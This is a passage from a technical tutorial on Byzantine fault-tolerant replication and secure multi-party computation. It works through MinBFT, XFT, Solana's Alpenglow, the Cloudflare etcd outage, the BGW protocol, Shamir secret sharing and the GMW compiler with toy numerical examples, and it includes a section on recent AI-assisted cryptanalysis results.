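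Another approach uses a small piece of trusted hardware to prevent equivocation. In MinBFT, which Veronese and colleagues published in 2013, each replica has a tamper-resistant counter that attaches the next number to every message and signs the two together. The counter never signs two messages with the same number, and the other replicas don't process a message if an earlier number is missing. Two quorums of f + 1 out of 2f + 1 replicas can overlap in only one replica, which may be faulty. But that replica can't send the quorums conflicting messages or hide from one what it sent the other, so the worst it can do is stop sending messages. MinBFT also needs only two of PBFT's three phases.

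The whole guarantee now depends on the counter. If an attacker extracts the counter's signing key, the faulty replica can equivocate again, and there are too few other replicas to contain the damage. This is realistic, since the Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted keys from SGX, the protected area in many Intel processors.

XFT, or cross fault tolerance, relaxes the assumption about the network instead. Liu, Viotti and colleagues proposed it in 2016, arguing that an attacker who controls some replicas in a worldwide service often can't also control the connections between the others. Their protocol uses 2f + 1 replicas and stays correct with lying replicas as long as a majority of replicas are honest and can reach one another in time. PBFT needs f more replicas because a silent replica may be honest but slow while one that answers is lying. With three replicas, XFT tolerates one liar if the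 other two can reach each other in time. If one lies while another is cut off, the service may give wrong results. When no replica lies, XFT tolerates crashes and network delays as well as a crash-tolerant protocol does.

The blockchain Solana now uses separate allowances on a large scale. Its validators, the machines that vote on new blocks of transactions, have voting power proportional to the cryptocurrency they have staked. In *Alpenglow*, Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2025) announced a protocol that tolerates malicious validators with up to 20% of the stake and unresponsive ones with another 20%. If f is a fifth of the votes, this is UpRight's formula with u = 2f and r = f, which gives 5f + 1. *Odontoceti* (2025), which presents a different 5f + 1 protocol, also lists Alpenglow as a 5f + 1 design.

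Alpenglow tolerates less malicious stake than a classical protocol, which would tolerate almost 33%. In exchange, it is faster and can survive more faults in total, up to 40% of the stake if half of that is only silent. A block becomes final after one round of voting if 80% of the stake takes part, or after two rounds if only 60% responds. Both procedures run at the same time, and the block is final as soon as either one finishes.

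zkSecurity explains why one round can be enough, using a simplified protocol. Take six validators, one of them malicious, and suppose that a validator finalises a block after seeing five votes for it. The others may not have seen all those votes and may time out. The next leader then collects timeout reports from five validators. These five and the five voters share at least four members, of whom at least three are honest, so most of the reports mention the block and the leader has to build on it. With four validators, three votes and three reports are only guaranteed to share one honest member. One report out of three isn't a majority, which is why protocols with 3f + 1 members normally need a second round of voting, as PBFT does with its commit step.

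Alpenglow replaced TowerBFT on Solana's main network on October 21, 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Solana activates Alpenglow and replaces TowerBFT on mainnet*. Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer criticised TowerBFT's slow finality and lack of formal safety guarantees in *SIMD-0326*, their proposal to validators. Alpenglow's voting component, Votor, is running, but Rotor, which will distribute the block data, has no launch date yet.

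The designers expected a median time to finality of about 150 milliseconds, down from about 12.8 seconds. That estimate came from simulations that left out computing time, and *Odontoceti* notes that the geographic concentration of Solana's stake also improved the simulated results. The Solana Foundation calls 150 milliseconds a target. The activation shows that the network can run the protocol, but determining its typical speed requires measurements over a longer period.

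### An outage that nobody lied to cause

Ordinary companies also encounter faults more complicated than a crash. On November 2, 2020, a network switch at the internet company Cloudflare partly failed for six minutes, and customers had trouble using the company's dashboard and API for more than six and a half hours. In *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Cloudflare engineers Lianza and Snook trace the outage to a three-machine cluster running etcd, a Raft-based store that other systems use for coordination.

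The switch stopped node 1 from reaching node 3, the leader, but both could still communicate with node 2. Node 1 therefore treated the leader as failed and repeatedly started elections in which it voted for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. Raft accepts no new writes during an election, so the cluster became read-only.

Two database clusters could then no longer report through etcd that their main servers were healthy, so an automatic system promoted replacements. A bug forced this system to rebuild every other copy of a database after each promotion. Rebuilding the copies of the database that checked users' logins took hours, and the new main server was overloaded in the meantime. At worst, only about 75% of API requests succeeded, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal.

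Despite the article's title, this wasn't a Byzantine fault in the usual sense. Nodes 1 and 3 had different views of the situation, but no machine sent false messages or conflicting messages to different nodes. In a postscript, Lianza and Snook accepted other engineers' objection that "omission fault" was the better description and that systems can tolerate such faults without Byzantine protocols. Raft's optional PreVote check addresses this pattern. Before calling an election, a node asks the others whether they would support it, and those still receiving messages from the leader refuse. Node 2 would have refused node 1, and nodes 2 and 3 could have carried on.

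The July 2008 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service is a better example of a Byzantine fault without an attacker. The service went down for several hours after single-bit errors corrupted some of the status messages its servers passed to one another. The messages were still readable but contained false information, which the servers spread. Amazon responded by adding checksums to detect such corruption, which adds much less overhead than running PBFT.

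### Do data centres need Byzantine fault tolerance?

Lianza and Snook write that most general-purpose cluster managers don't use Byzantine fault tolerance because protocols like Raft are faster and easier to understand. They argue that a simple protocol with a known weakness to a rare failure is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement correctly or debug. The outage partly supports their argument. A bug in recovering the databases turned a six-minute fault into hours of disruption, and a Byzantine protocol for etcd wouldn't have fixed that bug.

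Castro (2001) argues the opposite in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the thesis that followed the paper. He identifies software bugs, operator mistakes and malicious attacks as major causes of service interruptions, and all three can make a machine behave arbitrarily. A crash-tolerant service may fail if even one replica behaves arbitrarily. Checksums detect messages corrupted in transit, but a compromised or buggy replica can attach a valid checksum to a false message.

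Tolerating one faulty replica out of four only helps if the other three are still working. Companies usually run the same program on every replica, so an input that triggers a bug in one may trigger it in all four, and an attacker who can break into one can use the same method on the rest. Suppose each replica has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that two or more out of four are compromised is about 0.06%. If the cause is a single shared flaw, the chance is still 1%, the same as with one replica.

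Castro and Liskov explicitly assume that replicas fail independently. To make this plausible when there are attackers, they recommend that each replica run different service code and a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. Separate teams could write the different versions of the code, an approach called N-version programming. But a 2020 blog post about their paper, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, argues that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Knight and Leveson found the same in a 1986 experiment, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

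Castro concedes in his thesis that replication of any kind provides little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, but identical replicas still help with some failures. Bugs that depend on timing or on a gradual memory leak rarely strike every machine at the same moment, so PBFT can mask them. Giving the replicas different administrators also protects against one careless or dishonest administrator, and it doesn't require rewriting the software. However, a company that runs identical replicas under one team of administrators would need a fourth machine and several times as many messages without getting much protection from its most serious threats. For that company, crash tolerance with checksums and well-tested recovery procedures is usually the better choice.

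The case for Byzantine fault tolerance is much stronger when the replicas belong to organisations that don't trust one another. However carefully a company runs its own replicas, it can't stop another company's replica from lying. Separate owners' mistakes and motives are also less correlated. Lianza and Snook say that current research on these protocols concentrates on such systems, which include blockchains. But replicas with separate owners may still run the same software. If validators holding more than 20% of Solana's stake ran a program with the same exploitable flaw, a single attacker could exceed Alpenglow's allowance for malicious stake, even if all the validators' owners were honest.

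## Computing on shared secrets against an unbounded adversary

The replicas in PBFT can read the data they process, so a single semi-honest replica can copy everything. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that a group of parties can compute any function of data that none of them can read. Their protocol, BGW, has information-theoretic security, meaning that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't break it. It assumes that every pair of parties has a private channel, and that the adversary corrupts fewer than half of the parties if it is semi-honest or fewer than a third if it is malicious. Both limits come from properties of polynomials.

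### Adding and multiplying shares

In the salary example, every share was needed to recover a secret, so one missing party could block the result. Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979, lets any t + 1 of the n parties recover the secret, while any t of them learn nothing about it. The dealer, who owns the secret, picks a random polynomial of degree at most t whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives party i the polynomial's value at i. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than n.

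Cramer and colleagues work through an example with five parties, t = 2 and arithmetic modulo 11. To share the number 7, the dealer draws the random coefficients 4 and 1, which gives f(X) = 7 + 4X + X². The shares are 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three parties can recover f(0). For parties 3, 4 and 5, the formula is 10·6 + 7·6 + 6·8 = 150, which is 7 modulo 11. The multipliers 10, 7 and 6 depend only on which parties take part. Two parties learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets there is exactly one polynomial that fits it and their two shares.

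Now suppose the parties also hold shares of a second secret, 2, from the polynomial 2 + 6X + 2X². Each party adds or multiplies its own two shares:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Party 5 | Degree | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First secret | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Second secret | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Product | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 14, or 3 modulo 11 |

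The sums are valid shares of 9, and the parties computed them without sending any messages. The products also lie on a polynomial with the right value at 0, but that polynomial has degree 4 because it is the product of two quadratics. If parties 3, 4 and 5 applied their old formula to it, they would get 6 instead of 3. Recovering the product takes all five parties, with the multipliers 5, 1, 10, 6 and 1. Multiplying by a third secret would raise the degree to 6, and five parties would then be too few.

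The parties therefore bring the degree back down after every multiplication. In a simplified method by Gennaro, Rabin and Rabin, each party treats its product as a new secret and shares it using a fresh random quadratic. Each party then combines the five new shares it holds, using the multipliers 5, 1, 10, 6 and 1. This uses only addition and multiplication by known constants, so the results are shares of 3 on a random quadratic. With five parties, each multiplication of two secrets requires 20 messages.

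Additions and multiplications are enough to compute any function. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", then "not b" is 1 − b and "b and c" is b·c. The semi-honest limit comes from multiplication, which produces a polynomial of degree 2t. Determining that polynomial takes 2t + 1 points, so n must be at least 2t + 1.

### Correcting false shares

A malicious party can report a false share when the others try to recover a secret. Suppose four parties, at most one of them corrupted, hold the shares 0, 4, 8 and 1 of the secret 7, from the line 7 + 4X modulo 11. If party 2 reports 9 instead of 4, the other three points still lie on one line, and every other line passes through at most two of the four reported points. The parties can therefore find the right line without knowing in advance who lied.

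With only three parties, the reported shares would be 0, 9 and 8. Each pair of these points defines a line, and the three lines give the secrets 2, 7 and 0. The parties can tell that somebody lied, but not which secret is right.

The same reasoning works for any t. The true polynomial matches at least n − t reported shares. A different polynomial of degree t can match at most t honest shares, plus up to t false ones. The true polynomial is certain to match the most shares if n − t is greater than 2t, so n must be at least 3t + 1. Shamir's shares form a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, so fast decoding algorithms can find the right polynomial.

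### Dealers who hand out inconsistent shares

Error correction only works if the honest parties' shares lie on one polynomial of degree t. In BGW every party deals shares of its own input, and a malicious dealer could hand out shares that fit no such polynomial. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. If the dealer is honest, the corrupted parties learn nothing about the secret, and the honest parties can always recover it. If the dealer cheats, the sharing step still fixes a single value, which the dealer can't change later.

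BGW achieves this by giving each party a whole polynomial instead of a single number. In a common variant, the dealer chooses a random symmetric polynomial in two variables. For four parties and t = 1, it might be S(x, y) = 7 + 4x + 4y + 3xy modulo 11, where S(0, 0) is the secret. Party i receives the line S(x, i):

| Party | Line | Share (value at 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7x | 0 |
| 2 | 4 + 10x | 4 |
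| 3 | 8 + 2x | 8 |
| 4 | 1 + 5x | 1 |

Because S is symmetric, party 1's line at 2 must equal party 2's line at 1, and both are 3. Every pair of parties makes this comparison privately, and disputes go through three steps:

1. If two parties' values differ, they complain publicly, and the dealer must broadcast the correct value.
2. If that value contradicts a party's line, the party accuses the dealer, who must broadcast the whole line.
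3. If more than t parties accuse the dealer or find that a published line contradicts their own, everyone rejects the dealer and uses a default input such as 0.

An honest dealer reveals nothing new to the adversary in this process. Two honest parties never disagree about an honest dealer's values, so the dealer only has to publish values that a corrupted party already knew.

Multiplication needs a further check. Products of shares lie on a polynomial of degree 2t, and correcting t errors on such a polynomial would take 4t + 1 parties. With only 3t + 1, each party has to prove that the product it shares is correct. It hands out additional polynomials that let every other party check the multiplication at one point. At least 2t + 1 parties are honest, and two polynomials of degree 2t that agree at 2t + 1 points are identical, so a false product would fail at least one honest party's check.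 Nobody published a full proof of BGW for more than two decades, and the eventual proof had to add a new procedure for this step.

No protocol that uses only private channels can tolerate a third or more malicious parties, because it could also solve the Byzantine generals problem when a third or more of the generals are traitors, which is impossible without signatures. Signatures don't help here because an adversary with unlimited computing power could forge them.

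These limits assume that any group of up to t parties might conspire. Hirt and Maurer found a more general condition for perfect security against malicious parties, which is that no three possible groups of conspirators together include every party. Suppose that 40 parties belong to two rival camps of 20, and that the conspirators might be up to 18 members of one camp or up to three parties drawn from both. Three such groups cover at most 18 + 18 + 3 = 39 parties, so perfect security is possible even though 18 of the 40 may be malicious.

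### Returning to half with a tiny chance of error

In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit on malicious parties from a third back to a half by assuming a broadcast channel and accepting a very small chance of failure. With 2t + 1 parties there are too few shares to correct t errors, so the parties need another way to recognise a false share.

The parties can use secret-key tags to detect false shares. Suppose party 2 holds the share 4, and party 1 holds a secret key made up of two random numbers, 3 and 5. The dealer gives party 2 the tag 3·4 + 5 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. When party 2 reveals its share and tag, party 1 recomputes the tag from the share and checks that the two tags match. To pass off 9 as its share, party 2 would need the tag 3·9 + 5 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11. Party 2's real share and tag are consistent with eleven possible keys, each of which gives a different tag for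 9, so its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11. With a modulus near 2⁶⁴, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion, however powerful party 2's computer is.

Each party holds a key to check every other party's share, and the parties accept a share only if at least t + 1 of them, including its owner, vouch for it. The t + 1 honest parties vouch for one another's shares, and the t corrupted parties are too few to get a false one accepted. A dishonest dealer could still hand out tags that don't match the keys, so the dealer also distributes spare tags and keys for the parties to open and test.

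Both of the extra assumptions are necessary. Cramer and colleagues list the largest number of corrupted parties for which every function can be computed so that the honest parties still get the result:

| Security | Semi-honest | Malicious, with broadcast | Malicious, without broadcast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | t < n/2 | t < n/3 | t < n/3 |
| Tiny chance of error | t < n/2 | t < n/2 | t < n/3 |
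| Adversary has limited computing power | t < n | t < n/2 | t < n/2 |

The last entry assumes signatures whose public keys everyone already knows.

### Why an unbounded adversary requires an honest majority

The salary protocol protected Ana even if everyone else was semi-honest and had unlimited computing power. Sums are a special case, and not every function can be computed with this protection. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a 1 if they want to work together and a 0 if they don't. They want to find out whether both hold a 1, but someone who holds a 0 should learn nothing about the other's answer.

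Consider a run in which both hold 0, and let T be the full list of messages they exchange:

- Ben must not learn Ana's answer, so T must also be possible if Ana holds 1 and Ben holds 0.
- Ana must not learn Ben's answer, so T must also be possible if Ana holds 0 and Ben holds 1.
- Each person's messages depend only on their own answer, their random numbers and the messages they have received. T must therefore be possible if both hold 1.

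In this last case the result should be "yes". But Ana sees exactly what she could have seen if Ben had held 0, when the result should be "no". She can't tell the two cases apart, so no protocol is both perfectly private and always correct. Allowing a tiny chance of error doesn't remove the problem. Neither does adding more parties if half of them may be corrupted, because Ana and Ben could each play half of the parties.

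Any protocol that gives Ana and Ben the right answer must send messages that contain some information about their inputs. With unlimited computing power, Ana could try every set of random numbers that Ben might have used and see which answers fit his messages. If her computing power is limited, she may not have time to finish the search.

### What limiting the adversary's computing power buys

Computational security covers only adversaries with limited computing power, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for them to solve. In return, two people can compute any function together, and a group can do so even if all but one of its members are corrupted. If the corrupted members are malicious, the honest ones have to accept security with abort. *Just How Fair is an Unreactive World?* (Raghuraman and Yang, 2023) traces this limit to a 1986 theorem by Cleve about coin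 tossing.

In practice, even BGW usually relies on hard problems, because its private channels would run over the internet, where the parties have to encrypt their messages. An attacker who records the encrypted shares and breaks the encryption years later can recover every input. By contrast, breaking a signature scheme years later doesn't change the result of a computation that has already finished.

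Public-key cryptography assumes that a handful of problems are hard. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that these assumptions deserve some suspicion because too few people have studied the problems to rule out better attacks. He wrote this after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found such an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. The model, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

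The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the small HAWK-256 version, the symmetry reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so Green thought longer keys would make it much harder to justify. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

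The security of RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026, Weis set a factoring record with Claude's help, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of the 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running for the full ten days. The result shows that 896-bit keys are too short, but not that factoring is easier than cryptographers had assumed.

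Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, considered 2048-bit keys still out of reach. Both were writing before December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or say how much easier an attack becomes. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. But they moved the deadline for replacing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

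An assumption can also weaken without endangering current keys. In November 2026 Anthropic found a quantum attack on module lattices, the structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. But at the standards' key sizes, the new attack takes far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group recommended continuing the move to these standards, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace.

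None of these results invalidates the proofs for the protocols that use such schemes. A typical proof shows that the protocol is secure if some problem is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof is still correct but no longer guarantees security. Engineers may then be able to keep the protocol and replace the scheme it uses. A flaw in the definition of security is harder to repair, because a protocol can satisfy the definition and still do something its users would object to.

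### When honest parties learn too much

The standard definition limits what the adversary can learn but not what honest parties can learn about one another. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky (2020), in *MPC with Friends and Foes*, show that a malicious party can exploit this in BGW. In the four-party example, party 2 sends its share, 4, to party 3, who is honest and already holds 8. Two points determine the line, so party 3 can work out that the secret is 7. In general, t corrupted parties can send their shares of everyone's inputs to one honest party, who then has t + 1 shares of each input, enough to recover them all. The adversary doesn't learn the inputs this way, so the attack doesn't violate the standard definition.

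This matters because people may not want even honest colleagues to know their secrets, and someone could break into an honest party's computer later. Telling honest parties to delete unexpected messages isn't reliable, because deletion can fail and the adversary can hide the information in messages the protocol requires it to send.

Alon and colleagues therefore propose "friends and foes" security. It requires a simulator for what the malicious parties see, as usual, and another for what any group of up to h honest parties sees, including anything the adversary sends them. Against adversaries with limited computing power, every function can be computed this way, with the honest parties guaranteed to get the result, exactly when 2t + h < n, where n is the number of parties and t is the maximum number that are malicious. Protecting against two malicious parties and pairs of curious honest ones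 takes at least seven parties, compared with five under the standard definition.

An ordinary protocol that tolerates t + h malicious parties would need nine parties in this example, and it might still not work. Alon and colleagues found protocols that are secure against t + 1 malicious parties but let t malicious parties leak information to an honest party. This is possible because the standard definition allows a corrupted party to learn anything it could have learned by submitting a different input to the trusted party. An honest party submits its real input, so that information can be more than it should learn.

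The stronger guarantee can also take more rounds. Ishai and colleagues designed a two-round protocol for five or more parties with one malicious party. If the honest parties catch the malicious party, they finish the computation by revealing their inputs to some of the other honest parties. Alon and colleagues proved that for some functions, no two-round protocol can meet the friends-and-foes definition with one malicious party and one curious honest party. With nine or more parties, three rounds are enough for every function.

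## Compiling a semi-honest protocol with zero-knowledge proofs

BGW tolerates false shares because the honest parties hold enough correct ones to outvote or repair them. This doesn't work when there are only two parties or when most parties may be corrupt. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (GMW) found a different defence against adversaries with limited computing power. Their compiler modifies a semi-honest protocol so that each party must prove that every message it sends follows the protocol. If a proof fails, the other parties stop.

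Goldreich's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1998) gave an almost complete proof that the compiler works, more than a decade after the result was first announced. It lists three things a malicious party can do that a semi-honest one can't: start with a different input, choose its "random" numbers deliberately, and send messages that the protocol doesn't prescribe. The compiler prevents the last two and limits the damage from the first.

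### A cheat that leaves no trace

Suppose Ana has two secret bits and Ben has paid to learn one of them. Ana shouldn't find out which one he chose, and Ben shouldn't learn the other. Cryptographers call this task oblivious transfer, and many protocols for secure computation use it as a building block. Here is a classic semi-honest protocol for it, with toy numbers:

1. Ana sends Ben the modulus 33. She knows its factors, 3 and 11, so she can compute cube roots modulo 33. For a modulus hundreds of digits long, the protocol assumes that nobody can do this without the factors.
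2. Ben wants the first bit. He draws two random numbers, 5 and 17. He cubes the 5, which gives 125, or 26 modulo 33. He leaves the 17 alone and sends the pair (26, 17).
3. Ana computes both cube roots, 5 and 8. She flips each of her bits if the matching root is odd, and sends Ben the results.
4. Ben knows that the first root is odd, so he flips the first bit back. He doesn't know the cube root of 17, so the second bit stays hidden.

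Ana sees two random-looking numbers whichever bit Ben wants, so she learns nothing about his choice. But a malicious Ben can pick 5 and 8, cube both, and learn both bits. He would then send Ana (26, 17), the same pair an honest Ben sent. Inspecting the message can't expose him, because he cheated in how he produced it.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The first of the compiler's two tools is a commitment, which *Malicious Security* (Heath, 2025) describes as the digital version of a locked box. The sender locks a value in the box, hands it over, and can send the key later. The box is "hiding" because the receiver can't see inside, and "binding" because the sender can't change the contents. A simple version publishes a hash (a fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse) of the value together with a long random number. To open the commitment, the sender reveals both. If Ben hashed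 only the value, Ana could hash "first" and "second" herself and see which result matched his commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. In the standard example, a map-colouring problem, Ana knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and she wants to convince Ben of this without showing him the colouring. She shuffles the three colours at random and sends a commitment to the colour of each point. Ben picks a line, Ana opens the commitments at its two ends, and Ben checks that the colours differ. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time.

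If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends or an end with no valid colour. In a network with ten lines, Ben has at least a 1 in 10 chance of finding such a line each round, so Ana's chance of passing all 200 rounds is less than one in a billion. This property is called soundness. The protocol also has completeness, meaning that an honest Ana always passes.

The proof is zero-knowledge because Ben sees only two different random colours in each round, and he could have produced such a record himself. To show this, a simulator guesses which line Ben will pick and commits to two different colours at its ends and arbitrary values everywhere else. If Ben picks another line, the simulator restarts him from just before that round and guesses again, which takes about ten attempts on average. This trick doesn't work for a cheating Ana because she can't rewind the real Ben.

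Any statement whose evidence a computer can check efficiently can be translated into the colouring problem, including "I computed this message correctly from the values in my locked boxes". Semi-honest parties need neither locked boxes nor zero-knowledge proofs, since they could simply promise not to change a value or announce that a statement is true.

### Following one message through the compiler

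The compiled protocol has three phases:

1. Input commitment: Each party commits to its input and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows what the commitment contains.
2. Coin generation: The parties jointly choose the random numbers that each of them will use. Only the owner learns them, but the other party holds commitments to them.
3. Emulation: The parties run the original protocol and attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message.

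In the transfer protocol, Ben starts by committing to his choice, "first". He then commits to 20 and 9, and Ana replies with 18 and 8. His random numbers are the sums modulo 33, which are 5 and 17. (The full protocol tosses individual bits, which Ben turns into numbers once he knows Ana's modulus.) Ana had to reply without seeing Ben's 20 and 9, and Ben couldn't change them afterwards, so the sums are random as long as one of the two is honest.

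When Ben sends a message m, both sides know his commitments u and the messages τ that he has received so far. He keeps secret his input x, his random numbers r, and the extra random numbers s that he used to make the commitments. He proves this statement:

**There exist x, r and s such that u = Commit(x, r; s) and m = Next(x, r, τ).**

The protocol's next-message function, Next, determines what an honest party sends. For Ben's message, x is "first", r is the pair 5 and 17, and τ is Ana's modulus, 33. Next cubes the 5 modulo 33 and leaves the 17 unchanged, so m must be (26, 17). The proof convinces Ana that this message is correct without revealing which of the two numbers Ben cubed.

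To learn both bits, Ben would need to know the cube roots of both numbers he sends. If he replaced the 17 with the cube of a number he picked himself, such as 2³ = 8, the statement he has to prove would be false and his proof would fail. If he could choose his own random numbers, he could work out that 17 is the cube of 8, choose 5 and 17, and truthfully prove that his message followed from them. The compiler therefore needs the coin-generation phase as well as the proofs.

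Ana also has to prove that she generated her modulus from the random numbers she committed to, and later that she masked the same two bits she had committed to.

The compiler's security proof also uses the proofs of knowledge from the first phase. The simulator can rewind a malicious party during its proof of knowledge to extract the party's effective input, then send that input to the trusted party. By Goldreich's theorem, two parties can compute any function this way and achieve security with abort, if suitable trapdoor one-way functions exist.

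### What the proofs cannot enforce

The proofs show that Ben's messages match the input he committed to, but not that this input is true. Carla could no longer choose her 753 after hearing the others' results, as she did in the salary protocol, but she could still commit to it at the start. Goldreich notes an exception: the others may have a way to verify an input. For example, Carla's employer could sign her salary, and she could prove that her commitment contains a number with a valid signature. She would then have to use her real salary or not take part.

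Zero-knowledge proofs can't stop a party from quitting early. With an honest majority, a second compiler handles this by having every party distribute its inputs and random numbers through verifiable secret sharing at the start. If a party quits, the others reconstruct its secrets and finish its part of the computation.

The compiler lets a malicious party substitute its input, so it restricts that party only to what Goldreich calls "augmented semi-honest" behaviour. The party picks any input at the start, then follows the protocol with properly random numbers, and may quit at any point. The original protocol has to be secure against this adversary, not just an ordinary semi-honest one. Suppose a protocol hides everyone's salary only if all the salaries are below 1,000. That may be good enough for semi-honest parties who earn less, but a malicious party could enter 5,000 and then follow the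 rules. The designer would have to fix the protocol or add the limit to the statement that each party proves. The general protocol that Goldreich compiles doesn't have this weakness.

### A protocol that is secure only against the stronger adversary

Because a malicious adversary is free to substitute inputs, malicious security doesn't imply semi-honest security under the usual definitions, even though a malicious adversary can do everything a semi-honest one can. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain this in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*.

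A homework problem in Heath's *CS 598DH Secure Computation* gives an example. Ana and Ben each hold a 1 if they want to work together and a 0 if they don't, but this time only Ben receives the result. Ana sends Ben her bit in the protocol's only message, and Ben multiplies it by his own.

This protocol is secure against malicious adversaries, although it appears to offer no protection. A malicious Ben learns Ana's bit, but he could also learn it in the ideal world by giving the trusted party a 1, since the result would then equal Ana's bit. The simulator gives the trusted party a 1 and passes the result to Ben as Ana's message. A malicious Ana can only choose which bit to send, which is equivalent to choosing her input.

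Suppose Ben is semi-honest and holds a 0. Under the semi-honest definition, he must use his real input in the ideal world, so the trusted party always sends him 0. His simulator must produce Ana's message from only his input and output, which are both 0 whether Ana's bit is 0 or 1. No simulator can get the message right in both cases, so the protocol fails the semi-honest definition.

The example depends on Ana receiving no result. If Ben had to report the result to her, a malicious Ben could read a 1 and report a 0. In the ideal world, he would have to submit a 1 to learn her bit, and the trusted party would then tell Ana 1 unless he aborted.

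Hazay and Lindell fix this by letting the semi-honest adversary change its input too. Malicious security then implies semi-honest security, so the one-message protocol counts as secure under both definitions. But if Ben holds a 0 and follows the protocol, he still finds out that Ana wanted to work with him. If that matters to Ana, she needs a protocol that meets the original semi-honest definition as well as the malicious one, or she should avoid computing a function that would reveal her answer to anyone who lies about their input.

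### Why the proofs were so expensive

Goldreich described his general results as showing that secure protocols are possible in principle, and recommended against using them in practice. The main difficulty is that the parties must prove statements about the protocol's code. According to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, this generally means writing the next-message function as a circuit. If the protocol encrypts something, the circuit must include the whole encryption algorithm.

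Even Ben's single message leads to a large circuit at realistic sizes. Multiplying two 2,048-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 4.2 million single-bit multiplications. Cubing a number takes two such multiplications, and the statement also covers the commitments. Translating the statement into the colouring problem would produce a network with millions of lines. Ana would need tens of millions of rounds to be confident in the proof, and Ben would have to commit to the colour of every point in each round.

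The original compiler also tossed its coins one after another, so the number of rounds grew with the number of coins. Lindell (2003), in *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation*, showed how to toss them all at once. In his protocol, a party announces a long random string and proves in zero knowledge that its commitment contains that string, instead of opening the commitment. The simulator can fake this proof, so it doesn't have to guess the whole string in advance. The compiled protocol then needs only a constant factor more rounds than the semi-honest protocol.

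Shorter proofs eventually made an implementation possible. *Is the Classical GMW Paradigm Practical?* (Abascal, Faghihi Sereshgi and colleagues, 2020) presents the first working two-party protocol with malicious security based on the GMW approach. The protocol starts from garbled circuits, in which one party sends the other an encrypted version of the function to evaluate. The sender publishes one garbled circuit with a "sublinear" proof that it is correct, meaning that the proof's length grows more slowly than the computation it covers. The receiver doesn't have to be online at this stage. Once the inputs are known, the parties do only slightly more work than in the semi-honest protocol, and the extra work depends mostly on the size of the inputs, not the circuit.

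Abascal and colleagues' main version also treats oblivious transfer as a black box, so the proof does not cover its code. They found that a simpler version without this separation was less efficient. The small overhead applies to the online stage, though, and the sender must still construct the proof beforehand.

Abascal and colleagues' implementation hasn't changed the general view of the compiler. In *Malicious Security and the GMW Compiler*, Heath (2025) still calls it potentially "quite expensive" for any protocol that uses cryptographic operations, and values it mainly as evidence that efficient maliciously secure protocols might exist. That seems right for a compiler that has to handle any protocol, whereas Abascal and colleagues could choose one that suited their proofs.

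### Enforcing honesty without looking at the code

A compiler can avoid zero-knowledge proofs by treating the semi-honest protocol as a black box, running it without proving anything about its code. Ishai, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2010) describe such a compiler, first presented in 2008, in *Founding Cryptography on Oblivious Transfer*. It combines a semi-honest two-party protocol with a protocol like BGW that withstands malicious parties as long as enough parties are honest.

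Ana and Ben imagine a group of servers that run the BGW-style protocol on their behalf. They simulate each server by jointly computing its messages with the semi-honest protocol, so neither normally sees a server's data. Each also has a watchlist, kept secret from the other, of servers whose complete internal state they can see. Each checks that the servers on their own list behave correctly.

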